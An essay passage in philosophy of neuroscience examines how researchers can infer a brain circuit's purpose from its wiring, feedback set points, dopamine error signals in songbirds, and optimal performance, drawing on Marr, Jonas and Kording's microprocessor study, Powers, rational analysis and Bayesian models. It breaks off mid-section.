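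Shagrir and Bechtel draw attention to a passage in which Marr resists saying that the circuit has found an edge. The word "edge," he wrote, makes us think of a real physical boundary, while the filter supplies only zero values of a second derivative. He warned that "we have no right to call these edges" unless we can say why.

Marr and Ellen Hildreth gave a reason in 1980. Brightness in an image tends to change sharply where one surface ends and another begins, where a surface changes color, or where a shadow falls. They proposed comparing filters with different amounts of blur. If filters of several neighboring sizes have a zero-crossing in the same place, a single physical cause probably produced it. As with stereo matching, the argument relies on facts about surfaces and light rather than neurons.

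But the argument shows only that zero-crossings are a good guide to physical changes in the scene, not that the filter is for finding them. In 1982 Mandyam Srinivasan, Simon Laughlin and Andreas Dubs proposed that similar processing in the retina saves signaling capacity, because neighboring points usually have similar brightness and cells need only signal how a point differs from the value predicted from its neighbors. The example fits this proposal equally well. The brightness values run from 10 to 22, but the filtered values run only from −2 to 2, so a cell with a limited range of responses could signal them more easily. One filter might do both jobs, and we can't tell from its formula whether either is its purpose.

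The same problem arises in the visual cortex, where Marr and Hildreth suggested that the oriented cells Hubel and Wiesel had discovered detect zero-crossings. In 1988 Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained an artificial neural network to recover the curvature of surfaces from their shading, using images of smoothly curved surfaces under different lighting. A learning algorithm adjusted the network's connections to reduce errors in its estimates of how strongly each surface curved and in which direction. The training images contained no bars or edges, but when the researchers tested the units between the network's input and output, many responded to bars and edges at particular orientations, much as cells in the visual cortex do.

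A physiologist who recorded from these units would probably have called them edge detectors. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that identifying a cell's role requires knowing both what it responds to and its "projective field," the pattern of its connections to later stages. This is an argument for studying more of the circuit, since tracing the connections forward would reveal that the units contribute to an estimate of curvature.

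Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained similar units in 1996 without giving their model any task involving edges or shapes. Their model describes each small patch of a photograph as a sum of basic patterns, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, in amounts a₁, a₂ and so on. It adjusts the patterns and the amounts to make the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ).

The first term sums the errors, point by point, between the patch I and the model's reconstruction of it. The second term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that favors describing the patch with only a few patterns at a time, which is called a sparse code. After the model was trained on photographs of natural scenes, most of its patterns were small, oriented and striped, like the stimuli that many cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly.

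Cells of this kind might therefore find edges, help to recover shape from shading, or describe natural images efficiently. These possibilities are compatible, and one may partly explain another, since edges are so common in natural scenes that any efficient description is likely to use them. But finding that the cells respond to oriented edges does not establish which of these they are for. The sparse-coding objective also leaves open why a sparse code would be useful. It might save the brain energy or make later learning easier, but neither benefit is part of the formula.

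Discoveries about wiring can still change researchers' minds about the task. Shagrir and Bechtel give the example of connections that run backward through the cortex, from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Rafael Lorente de Nó's research in the 1930s showed how common these were, but Marr was skeptical of theories that gave expectations a large role in vision, since we often see things we do not expect. More recently, several theorists have proposed that the backward connections carry predictions, and that vision works by predicting sensory input and then processing mainly the errors. The wiring makes this proposal more plausible, but it doesn't settle whether prediction is a goal of vision or a way of achieving some other goal, such as recognizing objects quickly.

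### Testing the methods on a computer chip

Neuroscientists can rarely check their conclusions about a circuit against a known answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor whose close relatives ran early home computers and Atari's game console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among all 3,510 of its transistors, so it could be simulated exactly. Jonas and Kording simulated it starting up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as if it were a behavior of an animal.

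In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the rest, when disabled, stopped only one game. They say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude from this that any of these is a "Donkey Kong transistor," because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that different games happen to need at different moments.

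Their other methods had similar results:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the screen | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the latest pixel | Those transistors do not directly control brightness |
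| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, but none in *Pitfall* from the accumulator, which holds results, to other storage units | The accumulator does influence them |
| Summarizing all the activity with a few patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

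The brightness result also shows a limit of the first of the four uses of circuit knowledge. The idea that those transistors were for controlling brightness was false, but this test could not have ruled it out, because the transistors did carry information about the screen.

Jonas and Kording were asking how the chip processes information, not what it is for. They could recognize a misleading result because they already knew the textbook answer, which is that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. Their study is therefore good evidence that several standard methods can miss this kind of explanation even with unlimited data, but it does not prove that a complete description of a circuit could never reveal its purpose. Better methods might have recovered the textbook account, and somebody who had it could reasonably guess that the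 chip was built to follow programs, but could not tell from the circuit whether its owner had bought it for accounting or for games.

The study also suggests why it helps to start with a task. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. An experimenter who sets up that test has already decided that arithmetic is worth explaining.

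The main criticism is that a brain is not much like a microprocessor. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading." Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and their connections change as they learn. A processor runs any program on the same hardware, while in the brain, he says, "the software is the hardware." Evolution has also made brains highly specialized for tasks such as noticing an angry face.

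Jonas and Kording accept many of these differences but think that a method that fails on a small, fully accessible machine is suspect when applied to something far more complicated. Their argument is weaker against methods that look for specialized parts. A machine that keeps its games in separate memory is unlikely to have a transistor devoted to *Donkey Kong*, but a brain area may well be specialized for faces. The misleading tuning to brightness is harder to dismiss, because Lehky and Sejnowski found the same kind of problem in a network that learned its connections.

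### What counts as an error

We can also use the 6502 to test whether a complete wiring diagram would let us tell when a circuit has made a mistake. One of the chip's instructions makes it continue a program at an address stored in memory. The address takes up two neighboring bytes, and memory is divided into blocks of 256 bytes. When the first byte of the address is the last one in its block, the original 6502 reads the second byte from the start of the same block instead of the next block. The program then usually continues in the wrong place.

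Programmers call this a bug, although no transistor is broken. Every original 6502 does the same thing, so comparing chips would not reveal a fault, and an accurate simulation would reproduce the behavior. From the wiring alone, we could describe the chip as correctly carrying out a slightly peculiar instruction. The behavior is a mistake because the designers meant the instruction to read the next byte, and the makers of a later version corrected it. The peculiar behavior at the end of a block might lead an investigator to suspect a mistake, but that suspicion would be about what the designers intended.

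Saul Kripke made a more general point about machines in 1982. A machine built to add may slip a gear and give a wrong answer, and that error is as much a physical fact about the machine as its correct answers are. Its physical tendencies fit both the hypothesis that it is an adder that sometimes fails and the hypothesis that it perfectly computes a stranger function, which agrees with addition except when a gear slips. We naturally prefer the first description because we see a slipped gear as damage, which already assumes that the gear was supposed to stay in place.

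We still need to know the circuit to find out what kind of mistake has occurred. Suppose that the purpose of Marr's filter is to find where objects end. A damaged cell might signal a zero-crossing where the blurred brightness has none, and recording from the cell could reveal this. A healthy filter might also produce a zero-crossing at the border of a shadow, misleading the animal about where an object ends even though it has computed ∇²G ∗ I correctly. Like the response to the stripe painted on a wall, the response to the shadow counts as a mistake only because of the purpose we have supposed, and no recording from the filter could confirm that purpose.

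### How the answer depends on the account of purpose

An untrained network could, by chance, have exactly the same connection strengths as Lehky and Sejnowski's trained network. The two networks would have the same circuit, run the same algorithm and give the same output for every image, but philosophers would disagree about whether their units had the same purpose.

On a selected-effect account that counts learning as a kind of selection, units in the trained network are for estimating curvature, because training kept the connections that reduced errors about curvature. Units in the accidental network, like the organs of a person's chance duplicate, are not for anything. If this account is right, facts about a circuit and its algorithm can be excellent evidence of its purpose but cannot determine it, as Millikan's comparison with litmus paper illustrates.

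On the causal-role account, units in both networks have the same function when we ask how the networks estimate curvature. We could then determine what each unit contributes by tracing the connections. If we asked how the networks distinguish vertical bars from horizontal ones, the same units might have different functions, and we could not tell from the connections which question to ask. The account also makes it hard to call the 6502's bug a malfunction, since the chip never had the ability it supposedly failed to exercise.

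If purposes are contributions to survival, neither network has a purpose while it is in a laboratory computer. Either could acquire one as part of an animal that needs to judge the curvature of the ground, and both would acquire the same purpose if the animals and their habitats were alike. For Dennett, the wiring matters because it can make one interpretation more useful than another. "Estimates curvature" predicts what both networks will do with a new surface far better than "detects edges" does, so he could interpret them the same way despite their different histories. If investigators' interests determine purposes, investigators could use a complete map of the connections to check whether the network does what they care about, but the map wouldn't settle which interests they ought to have.

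## Set points and error signals as evidence of goals

A map of a circuit's connections is usually consistent with several purposes, but some mechanisms contain something that looks very much like a goal. A household thermostat has a dial, which its owner might set to 20 degrees Celsius. It compares this setting with the temperature it senses and turns on the heating when the temperature is too low. Anyone who took the device apart could find the parts that hold the target, make the comparison and switch on the heating. If brain circuits work the same way, we could perhaps find their goals by looking inside them.

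### The feedback account

This idea came out of early research on automatic control. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose respectable in science again. Scientists had distrusted it partly because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. The paper called behavior purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward some final condition, and admitted that this was vague. It defined the most important cases more strictly, calling behavior goal-directed when it is controlled by its current error, the difference between the present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose." Since this error exists now, no future event has to cause the behavior.

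A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. A clock does not, although somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not moving toward a final state. A snake strikes too fast to correct its movement by sight, so the strike itself involves no feedback. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum swing a glass more and more wildly as they bring it to their mouth, like a machine that overcorrects. Rosenblueth and his colleagues therefore suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback during purposeful movement. A quarter of a century later, Marr wrote that it was for learning motor skills.

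The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the account in 1961 and 1977. His standard example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 percent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, sets out Nagel's three conditions:

- **Plasticity.** The system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes.
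- **Persistence.** When something pushes the system off course, it adjusts in a way that brings it back.
- **Independence.** General laws of nature do not already tie the relevant variables together. A steam engine's governor has spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up, which closes the steam valve. Until somebody connects the governor to the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

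A system has state G as its goal if the arrangement of its parts makes it respond to departures from G in ways that tend to restore G.

### Finding out what a system regulates

Experimenters can apply this definition by disturbing a system and measuring what it resists. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, worked out the mathematics. In a simple version, a disturbance would shift some variable by an amount d if nothing opposed it. The system pushes back K times as hard as whatever shift x remains. Then

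x = d − Kx, so x = d / (1 + K).

In Powers's experiments, people used a stick to control a bar of light on a screen while a computer added random disturbances. The loop gain K was typically at least 30, so at most about 1/31 of a disturbance, or 3 percent, moved the bar. A variable that the system does not regulate would move by the full amount.

The same reasoning can reveal the value of a target. Suppose an animal gets one food pellet for every 10 lever presses and presses 20 times a minute, earning two pellets a minute. If it is regulating its supply of pellets, it should press only 10 times a minute when an experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, and stop pressing when the experimenter adds two. Powers reports that animals do stop pressing when free food arrives at the rate they had been earning it.

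These tests reveal little about the algorithm. A bird whose eyes are fixed in its head will turn its head to follow a bug, and the two movements match almost exactly. Powers points out that this match comes from the geometry of keeping an image in one place on the retina. Any system that corrected errors strongly enough would produce it, whatever its internal workings.

### Working through a thermostat

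When somebody opens a window on a cold day, the heating comes on and the room returns to 20 degrees. The thermostat is clearly regulating something, but it could be the temperature of the sensor, the temperature of the room, or the comfort of the people in it, since all three fell and recovered together. To find out which, we have to change some of them without changing the others.

| Intervention | What changes at first | What the heating does |
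|---|---|---|
| Put a hot lamp beside the thermostat | The sensor warms up, but the rest of the room does not | Turns off, and the room gets cold |
| Keep the sensor in a box at 20 degrees and open a window | The room and the people get colder, but the sensor does not | Does not respond to the cold |
| Give everybody a thick sweater | The people feel warmer, but both temperatures stay the same | Carries on as before |

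All three results suggest that the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, which illustrates Powers's rule that control systems control what they sense. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. Bending the strip with a pencil would also turn off the heating, so strictly speaking these thermostats regulate the bend of the strip.

The experiments in the table don't show what the regulation is for. They would come out the same way whether the owner installed the thermostat for comfort or to keep orchids alive. When the lamp heats the sensor, the thermostat's response is a failure only because somebody wanted a warm room. If its only job were to keep the sensor from getting too hot, the same response would be correct.

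A defender of the feedback account can reply that we have defined the system too narrowly. People who feel cold turn up the dial, and people in thick sweaters may turn it down. If we treat the person and the thermostat as one system, comfort is a regulated variable after all, and the sweater experiment would show it. This is a good reply because it explains what one feedback loop is for by finding a larger loop that uses it. But we then have to explain what the larger loop is for, and there may not always be a still larger loop that uses it.

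In 1973 Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light can establish that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the movement was for maintaining their oxygen supply, which normally varies with sunlight. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, says the benefit is more likely something else that goes with light, such as avoiding predators. If the benefit is avoiding predators, then on the selected-effect account that is what the regulation of light is for. The plankton could benefit without being able to sense predators, so there need not be a larger loop that regulates their safety. Experiments with light could therefore identify the regulated variable, but finding the purpose of the regulation would also require studying the predators.

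### Songbirds and their internal standard

Zebra finches provide some of the best evidence that a brain can contain a target. A young male memorizes an adult tutor's song, typically by the age of 35 days, and then practices, without any food reward, until his own song resembles it.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether the finch's brain produces an error signal. They recorded from the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many neurons that release dopamine. When animals work for food or juice, such neurons fire more if the reward is better than predicted and less if it is worse. While 26 adult finches sang, a computer detected a chosen syllable and, about 44 percent of the time, played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over it, which made the syllable sound wrong to the bird.

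Of the 125 neurons they recorded, 17 formed a distinct group. Their firing dropped by an average of 75 percent after a distorted syllable. It rose by 77 percent when the syllable was left alone, just after the distortion would have come. The group included 13 of the 14 neurons that the researchers had identified as connecting to Area X, a region finches need to learn song. Birds also corrected themselves, for example by singing a syllable at a higher pitch when the computer distorted only its low-pitched versions.

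When the researchers played recordings to birds that were not singing, these neurons responded in the same way to distorted and undistorted song, which counts against the idea that the birds simply dislike the noise. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* also counts against this idea, because it describes noise that made birds prefer a place.

Surprise alone cannot explain the results either. In a further test with 10 birds, the computer distorted one syllable 49 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time. For the first syllable, the distorted and undistorted versions were about equally surprising, yet firing fell after the distorted version and rose after the undistorted one. The bird's brain must therefore treat the undistorted version as better. If an undistorted syllable scores 1 and a distorted one scores 0, the expected scores are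 0.51 for the first syllable and 0.80 for the second. An undistorted version so exceeds the expected score by 0.49 for the first syllable and 0.20 for the second, and firing rose by 67 percent and 22 percent respectively. The drops after distortion fit this calculation less well, since they were about the same size for both syllables.

The experiment is strong evidence that the finch's brain evaluates what it hears against an internal standard, but it does not show what the standard is. The researchers distorted the bird's own song and did not compare it with the tutor's. An adult's song is usually a fairly good copy of its tutor's, so the standard could be either the tutor's song or the song the bird normally sings. As with the thermostat, we would need an intervention that distinguishes between the two. An experimenter might find a bird that had copied one syllable badly, and alter what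 it heard so that the syllable sounded more like the tutor's. Dopamine should rise if the standard is the tutor's song, and fall if it is the bird's usual one.

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, came closer to answering this by studying six young male birds as they learned to sing. They measured how close each attempt at a syllable came to the bird's own adult version, compared with its previous 11 attempts. Dopamine in Area X rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Dopamine also predicted how the song would change over the next few hundred attempts.

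This reasoning may be circular. If dopamine strengthens whatever the bird has just sung, it will shape the adult song, so early dopamine will match that song even if the brain stores no target. Two other findings make this explanation less likely. Kasdin and colleagues found that when a young bird was adding a sound from its tutor's syllable to its own, dopamine was higher after attempts that included the sound. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* describes an experiment in which removing dopamine from Area X during the learning period made young birds worse at copying their tutor.

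A thermostat's error signal depends on the distance from its target, whereas the finch's dopamine signal depends on whether an attempt is better or worse than recent ones. A poor attempt can therefore raise dopamine if the previous attempts were worse. This still requires some standard of better and worse, but Kasdin and colleagues say that nobody knows how the brain stores the target song or makes the comparison. Researchers have recorded the error signal and inferred the target. Dopamine in this pathway may also have other functions. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that it rises when a finch begins a song sequence, and that blocking it at that moment makes the adult song gradually deteriorate.

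We could know everything about the stored song and still not know what singing is for. In 2016 Makoto Araki and his colleagues reported that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learn the sounds of Bengalese finch song but keep the rhythm of their own species. Such a bird could match its stored song so well that its dopamine neurons registered hardly any error. Its song would still fail as courtship if female zebra finches ignored it.

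### Marbles, missing streams and broken thermostats

The feedback account also has trouble with systems much simpler than finches. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side and after any gentle push, so its behavior is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel's independence condition was supposed to exclude the marble, because its position fixes the force that pulls it back.

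Bedau argues that no version of this condition works. If the system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies as goal-directed, provided that temperature changes the band's length. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel weight qualifies when there is a magnet under it. Requiring disturbances and corrections to be independent excludes the pendulums, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since a good regulator matches its corrections to the disturbances. Nagel's last version allowed such a match if the system's own structure produced it, but a marble in a bowl also meets that condition, because its return depends on the bowl's structure.

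Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its rolling has no value. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the rolling would be good for the animal and would serve a goal. The marble would still move the same way, so on this view the goal depends on something outside the mechanism.

Defenders can reply that the marble has no target to compare its position with. Okasha suggests that if goal-directed processes have anything objective in common, it is probably an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. This excludes the marble, but it may also exclude the steam engine's governor. The governor's arms follow the engine's current speed, but its weights and linkages determine the speed it maintains, and no separate part obviously represents that speed. Defenders must also explain what makes an inner state represent a target. Nagel was less confident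 than his definition suggests. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes him as doubting that the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis. People before Newton, for example, thought that falling stones were goal-directed.

Inner targets are more helpful when the goal does not exist. Rosenblueth and his colleagues wrote that purposeful behavior needs signals from the goal, but a salmon may swim toward the stream where it hatched even after it has dried up. Okasha considers this a serious problem for defining goals by feedback alone. Powers avoids it by putting the target inside the animal, and the finches are a good example. Kasdin and colleagues separated their birds from the colony at about 47 days old, but they kept refining their songs for weeks with no tutor to listen to.

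A broken regulator's goal is harder to identify. Suppose the metal strip in a thermostat warps, and the device holds the room at 26 degrees with the dial at 20. It brings the room back to 26 after every disturbance, so by Nagel's conditions it is working perfectly and its goal is 26. Someone who believes in inner targets can say that the target is still 20 and the comparison has gone wrong. But we know this because a manufacturer printed numbers on the dial, and the set points in a brain have no labels. If the boiler fails instead, the thermostat will keep signaling for heat, and we can tell from the mechanism what the system is failing to do. If the thermostat itself burns out, it no longer contains a target or a comparison, though its owner would still say that it was for keeping the room warm.

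A person whose fever is rising may shiver at a body temperature of 38°C, while a person who has just run a race sweats at the same temperature. The feedback account explains this difference well, because fever raises the body's set point and running does not. But studying the feedback loop alone cannot show whether the higher set point is a fault or a defense. In 1975 Matthew Kluger and his colleagues infected desert iguanas with bacteria and found that more of them survived at fever temperatures than at normal ones, which suggests that fever can be a defense.

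## Good performance as evidence of a goal

For most human abilities, nobody has found a part that sets the goal, as a thermostat's dial sets the target temperature. Researchers more often infer a goal from how well people do something. If a system performs a task almost as well as possible, they conclude that performing the task is probably its goal.

Good performance is sometimes convincing evidence of a goal. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne showed people very faint flashes in a dark room. They calculated that people could see a flash when their rods absorbed only about 5 to 14 photons. The light fell on an area containing about 500 rods, so hardly any rod can have absorbed more than one photon. A single rod must therefore respond to a single photon, which is the smallest amount of light there is. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if rods had reached this limit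 and detecting faint light had nothing to do with why we have them.

The strength of this kind of evidence depends on a comparison. Suppose E is the finding that a system does a task nearly optimally, and G is the hypothesis that the task is its goal. Learning E multiplies the odds of G by

P(E | G) / P(E | not G).

For rods this ratio is large, because a cell with some other job would be very unlikely to detect single photons. A stone performs perfectly at staying where it is, but the ratio is 1, because it would stay there whether or not that was its goal. The ratio is also close to 1 when a different goal would lead to the same performance. In the town where all traffic moves at one speed, a navigation unit that minimizes distance also minimizes time.

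### Rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson turned the assumption of good performance into a method he called rational analysis. In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), he proposed to predict how people think from the structure of their environment, by assuming they respond to it optimally. The method has six steps, and his theory of memory is the standard example.

| Step | In the theory of memory |
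|---|---|
| 1. Specify the system's goals | Retrieve the facts that are useful now |
| 2. Model the environment to which the system is adapted | The chance p that a fact is useful depends on how often and how recently it was useful before |
| 3. Assume as little as possible about computing costs | Examining each fact costs C |
| 4. Derive the optimal behavior | Examine the likeliest facts first, and stop when pG is less than C, where G is the value of success |
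| 5. Compare the predictions with experiments | Check them against what people remember and how fast |
| 6. If the predictions are wrong, repeat | Revise the earlier steps |

In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler carried out the second step, studying the environment, by tracking which words appeared in *New York Times* headlines and in speech to young children, and which people sent Anderson email. The longer it had been since a word or sender last appeared, the less likely it was to appear next. The chance fell quickly at first and then more slowly, much as people's memory for a list does. Forgetting may therefore be a sensible way to keep useful facts easy to recall.

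This was an impressive result, because the curve came from newspapers and not from experiments on memory. It also makes it more likely that memory has the goal Anderson proposed. If memory were for keeping a complete record, we would have no reason to expect forgetting to follow the statistics of headlines. But curves of this shape are common. Averaging many simple decays with different speeds can produce one, so memories that merely faded might show a similar pattern. The same forgetting would also count as a failure if the goal were to keep a complete record.

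Anderson knew that evolution often fails to optimize, and he treated optimality as a hypothesis to judge by its predictions. In *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, Chater and Oaksford describe rational analysis as explaining why cognition is adaptive "with respect to its goals and the structure of its environment." They argue that it leads to a radical reinterpretation of experiments that seemed to show people reasoning badly.

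The best-known case is a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or just A.

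In 1994 Oaksford and Chater proposed that people treat the puzzle as a question about whether two things go together in the world. If you suspect that a rare mushroom causes a rare rash, it makes sense to ask people with the rash whether they ate the mushroom. You would learn little from asking people without the rash, since hardly any of them will have eaten it. People with the rash correspond to the 4 and people without it to the 7, so someone with this goal has good reason to prefer the 4.

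On this account, people who chose the 4 were succeeding at something else rather than failing at logic. The account also predicts that choices should change when the features are common. Experiments on this have had mixed results. Without such tests, the only evidence for the new goal would have been the choices it was meant to explain.

### Adding the cost of thinking

Anderson tried to assume very little about the limits on computation, whereas Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, make those limits central. They look for the algorithm that makes the best use of limited time and computing power, so an answer can count as optimal even if someone with unlimited time would improve on it. They point out that infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given observation. One reason to assume optimality is that it rules out many of these mechanisms.

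A small calculation shows what the costs add. Suppose a person estimates a quantity by averaging n samples, which gives an expected squared error of 100/n. If w is the importance of accuracy and c is the cost of each sample, the total cost is

100w/n + cn,

which is smallest when n = 10√(w/c). Someone for whom w and c are equal should take 10 samples. If she takes only five, she may still be optimal, provided that each sample costs her four times as much. She may also care only a quarter as much about accuracy, or she may simply have stopped too soon. The number of samples alone cannot tell us which.

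Experimenters can do better by changing one thing at a time, such as the payment for accurate answers, or by measuring how long each sample takes. Without such checks, a researcher can explain almost any shortfall by assuming that doing better would take too much time or effort. For example, people who predict the next item in a random sequence give the last few items too much weight. Some researchers think that people distrust old evidence because they expect the world to change, which is a mistaken belief in this task. Others think that keeping precise beliefs takes effort, so people let old evidence fade, which would be a good use of limited resources rather than a mistake.

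When commentators asked what this approach implies about human rationality, Lieder and Griffiths replied in *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* that it is a methodological advance that extends rational models to the processes of thought. This defense is reasonable, because a researcher can use optimality to search for algorithms without believing that people are optimal. But the method assumes a goal to find an algorithm, so the algorithm is weak evidence for the goal.

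### Optimizers and just-so stories

Philosophers had already raised a similar worry about Marr. In *Marr's Computational Theory of Vision*, Kitcher (1988) asked what vision would have to be like for Marr's project to succeed. She criticized him for making unwarranted optimizing assumptions, much as Gould and Lewontin had criticized biologists who treated every trait as a well-designed adaptation. Vision might instead be what the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran called a "bag of tricks," a collection of shortcuts that happened to work. If so, working out the best solution to a neatly stated problem might lead researchers away from what the brain does.

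Gilman (1996), in *Optimization and simplicity*, answered that Marr's theory is not purely an optimizing theory, and that some of the confusion arose because Marr did not build it the way he said such theories should be built. This fits Marr's remarks about the "poor man's version" of shape from shading and his willingness to replace an algorithm when experiments contradicted it.

Gilman also discussed how hard it is to identify and assess optimizing assumptions. Marr's edge detector does contain one. Marr and Hildreth wanted a blur that would keep details within a narrow range of sizes while drawing on only a small area of the image. These aims conflict, and the bell-shaped blur is the best possible compromise by one standard measure. In 1986 the computer scientist John Canny derived a different filter because he wanted one that misses few edges, places them accurately and marks each only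 once. Each filter is optimal for its designers' aims, but neither result shows what the retina is for. So although Gilman's answer clears Marr of assuming that the brain always finds the best solution, Marr still had to assume that the brain was working on the problem he had set.

The dispute returned in 2012, when Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis published "Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience." The title alludes to Rudyard Kipling's fanciful tales of how animals got their features. Bowers and Davis argued that Bayesian modelers can adjust a model's assumptions about beliefs, noise and goals to fit data they have already seen, and that they seldom compare the model with simpler non-Bayesian ones.

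In motion perception, for example, patterns with low contrast often look slower than they are. In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this by assuming that people expect things to move slowly and rely on this expectation when the evidence is weak. But in 2006 Peter Thompson and his colleagues reported that fast patterns can look faster at low contrast. A modeler can accommodate this too by changing the assumptions about noise or expectations, so critics ask what result could count against such a model.

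Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed the beliefs of Bayesian modelers, most of whom do not claim that people are optimal. They argued that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building models, and that scientists should judge it by how useful it is compared with specific alternatives, though experiments can still refute individual models.

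Both sides have a point, but the reply limits what we can learn about goals from Bayesian models. The argument about rods worked because rods do reach a physical limit. If a Bayesian model does not imply that people perform well, its success does not support an inference from good performance to a goal.

Independent measurements are the best answer to the charge that such explanations are made up to fit the data. In 2011 Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Simoncelli used people's judgments of tilted patterns to infer which orientations people seemed to expect, and then measured the orientations in photographs. People seemed to expect mostly vertical and horizontal orientations, and these were also the most common in the photographs, which the researchers could not have adjusted to fit the judgments.

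### Two observers who give the same answers

Bayesian models of perception have three parts:

- The **prior** gives the probability that the observer assigns to each possible state of the world before looking.
- The **likelihood** gives the probability of the observer's sensory measurement in each of those states, and so describes the noise in the senses.
- The **loss function** gives the cost of each possible error. It is an objective function, and an ideal observer makes its expected value as small as possible.

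The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. It describes what the observer should believe after looking. The observer then gives the answer with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose two observers judge how many centimeters a step is above or below the standard height. Each gets a noisy measurement m. Observer A expects steps to be the standard height on average, and A's loss is the squared error, so errors in both directions count equally. Observer B expects steps to be 1.41 centimeters lower on average. But B is afraid of tripping, so B's loss is 5.3 times as large for underestimating the height by a centimeter as for overestimating it by the same amount. Both observers' prior beliefs about the height are normal distributions, or bell curves, with a variance of 1.

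With squared loss, the best answer is the mean of the posterior, but B's best answer is higher. B should raise the answer until the step is 5.3 times as likely to be below it as above it, which is a 5.3/6.3, or 84 percent, chance of being below. On a bell curve, that point is one standard deviation above the mean.

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 1: mean of posterior | m/2 | m/2 − 0.71 |
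| Standard deviation of posterior | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Answer | m/2 | m/2 |
| Noise variance 4: mean of posterior | m/5 | m/5 − 1.13 |
| Standard deviation of posterior | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Answer | m/5 | m/5 − 0.24 |

When the noise variance is 1, B's caution exactly cancels B's low expectations, and the two observers give the same answer to every measurement. An observer who expected steps to be 2.83 centimeters lower and considered underestimates 43 times as bad would also agree with them. We therefore couldn't learn from any number of these judgments which observer wanted accuracy and which wanted to avoid a fall.

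In dim light, with a noise variance of 4, the observers rely more on their priors. B's low expectations now lower the posterior mean by 1.13 centimeters, while B's caution raises the answer by only 0.89. B's answers are therefore about 0.24 centimeters lower than A's, so an experimenter who dimmed the lights could tell the two observers apart.

This would not work for every pair. An Observer C could share A's prior but have a loss equal to the size of the error, not its square. C should then answer with the median of the posterior, while A answers with the mean. On a bell curve the two are the same, so A and C will agree in any light.

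Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, explain that the problem is general. They cite the complete class theorem, by which every admissible decision rule is optimal for some combination of prior and loss function, and they add that this combination is never unique. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. Even absurd behavior counts as optimal if we choose a loss function that assigns zero loss to whatever the person did and a very high loss to everything else.

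In inverse inference, researchers work back from behavior to an objective function by assuming that the system is at least nearly optimal for that function. Daunizeau and colleagues say that this can still produce a unique answer if researchers already know something about what the person believes and wants. Researchers have to get this knowledge from somewhere other than the person's choices. The same is true of premises about which goals are plausible or what counts as good reasoning, which are normative assumptions.

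### Measuring a loss function

If experimenters control what people believe, they can try to measure the loss function directly. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert did this in 2004 with a virtual pea shooter. People aimed it at a target while a computer scattered the peas unevenly around the point of aim.

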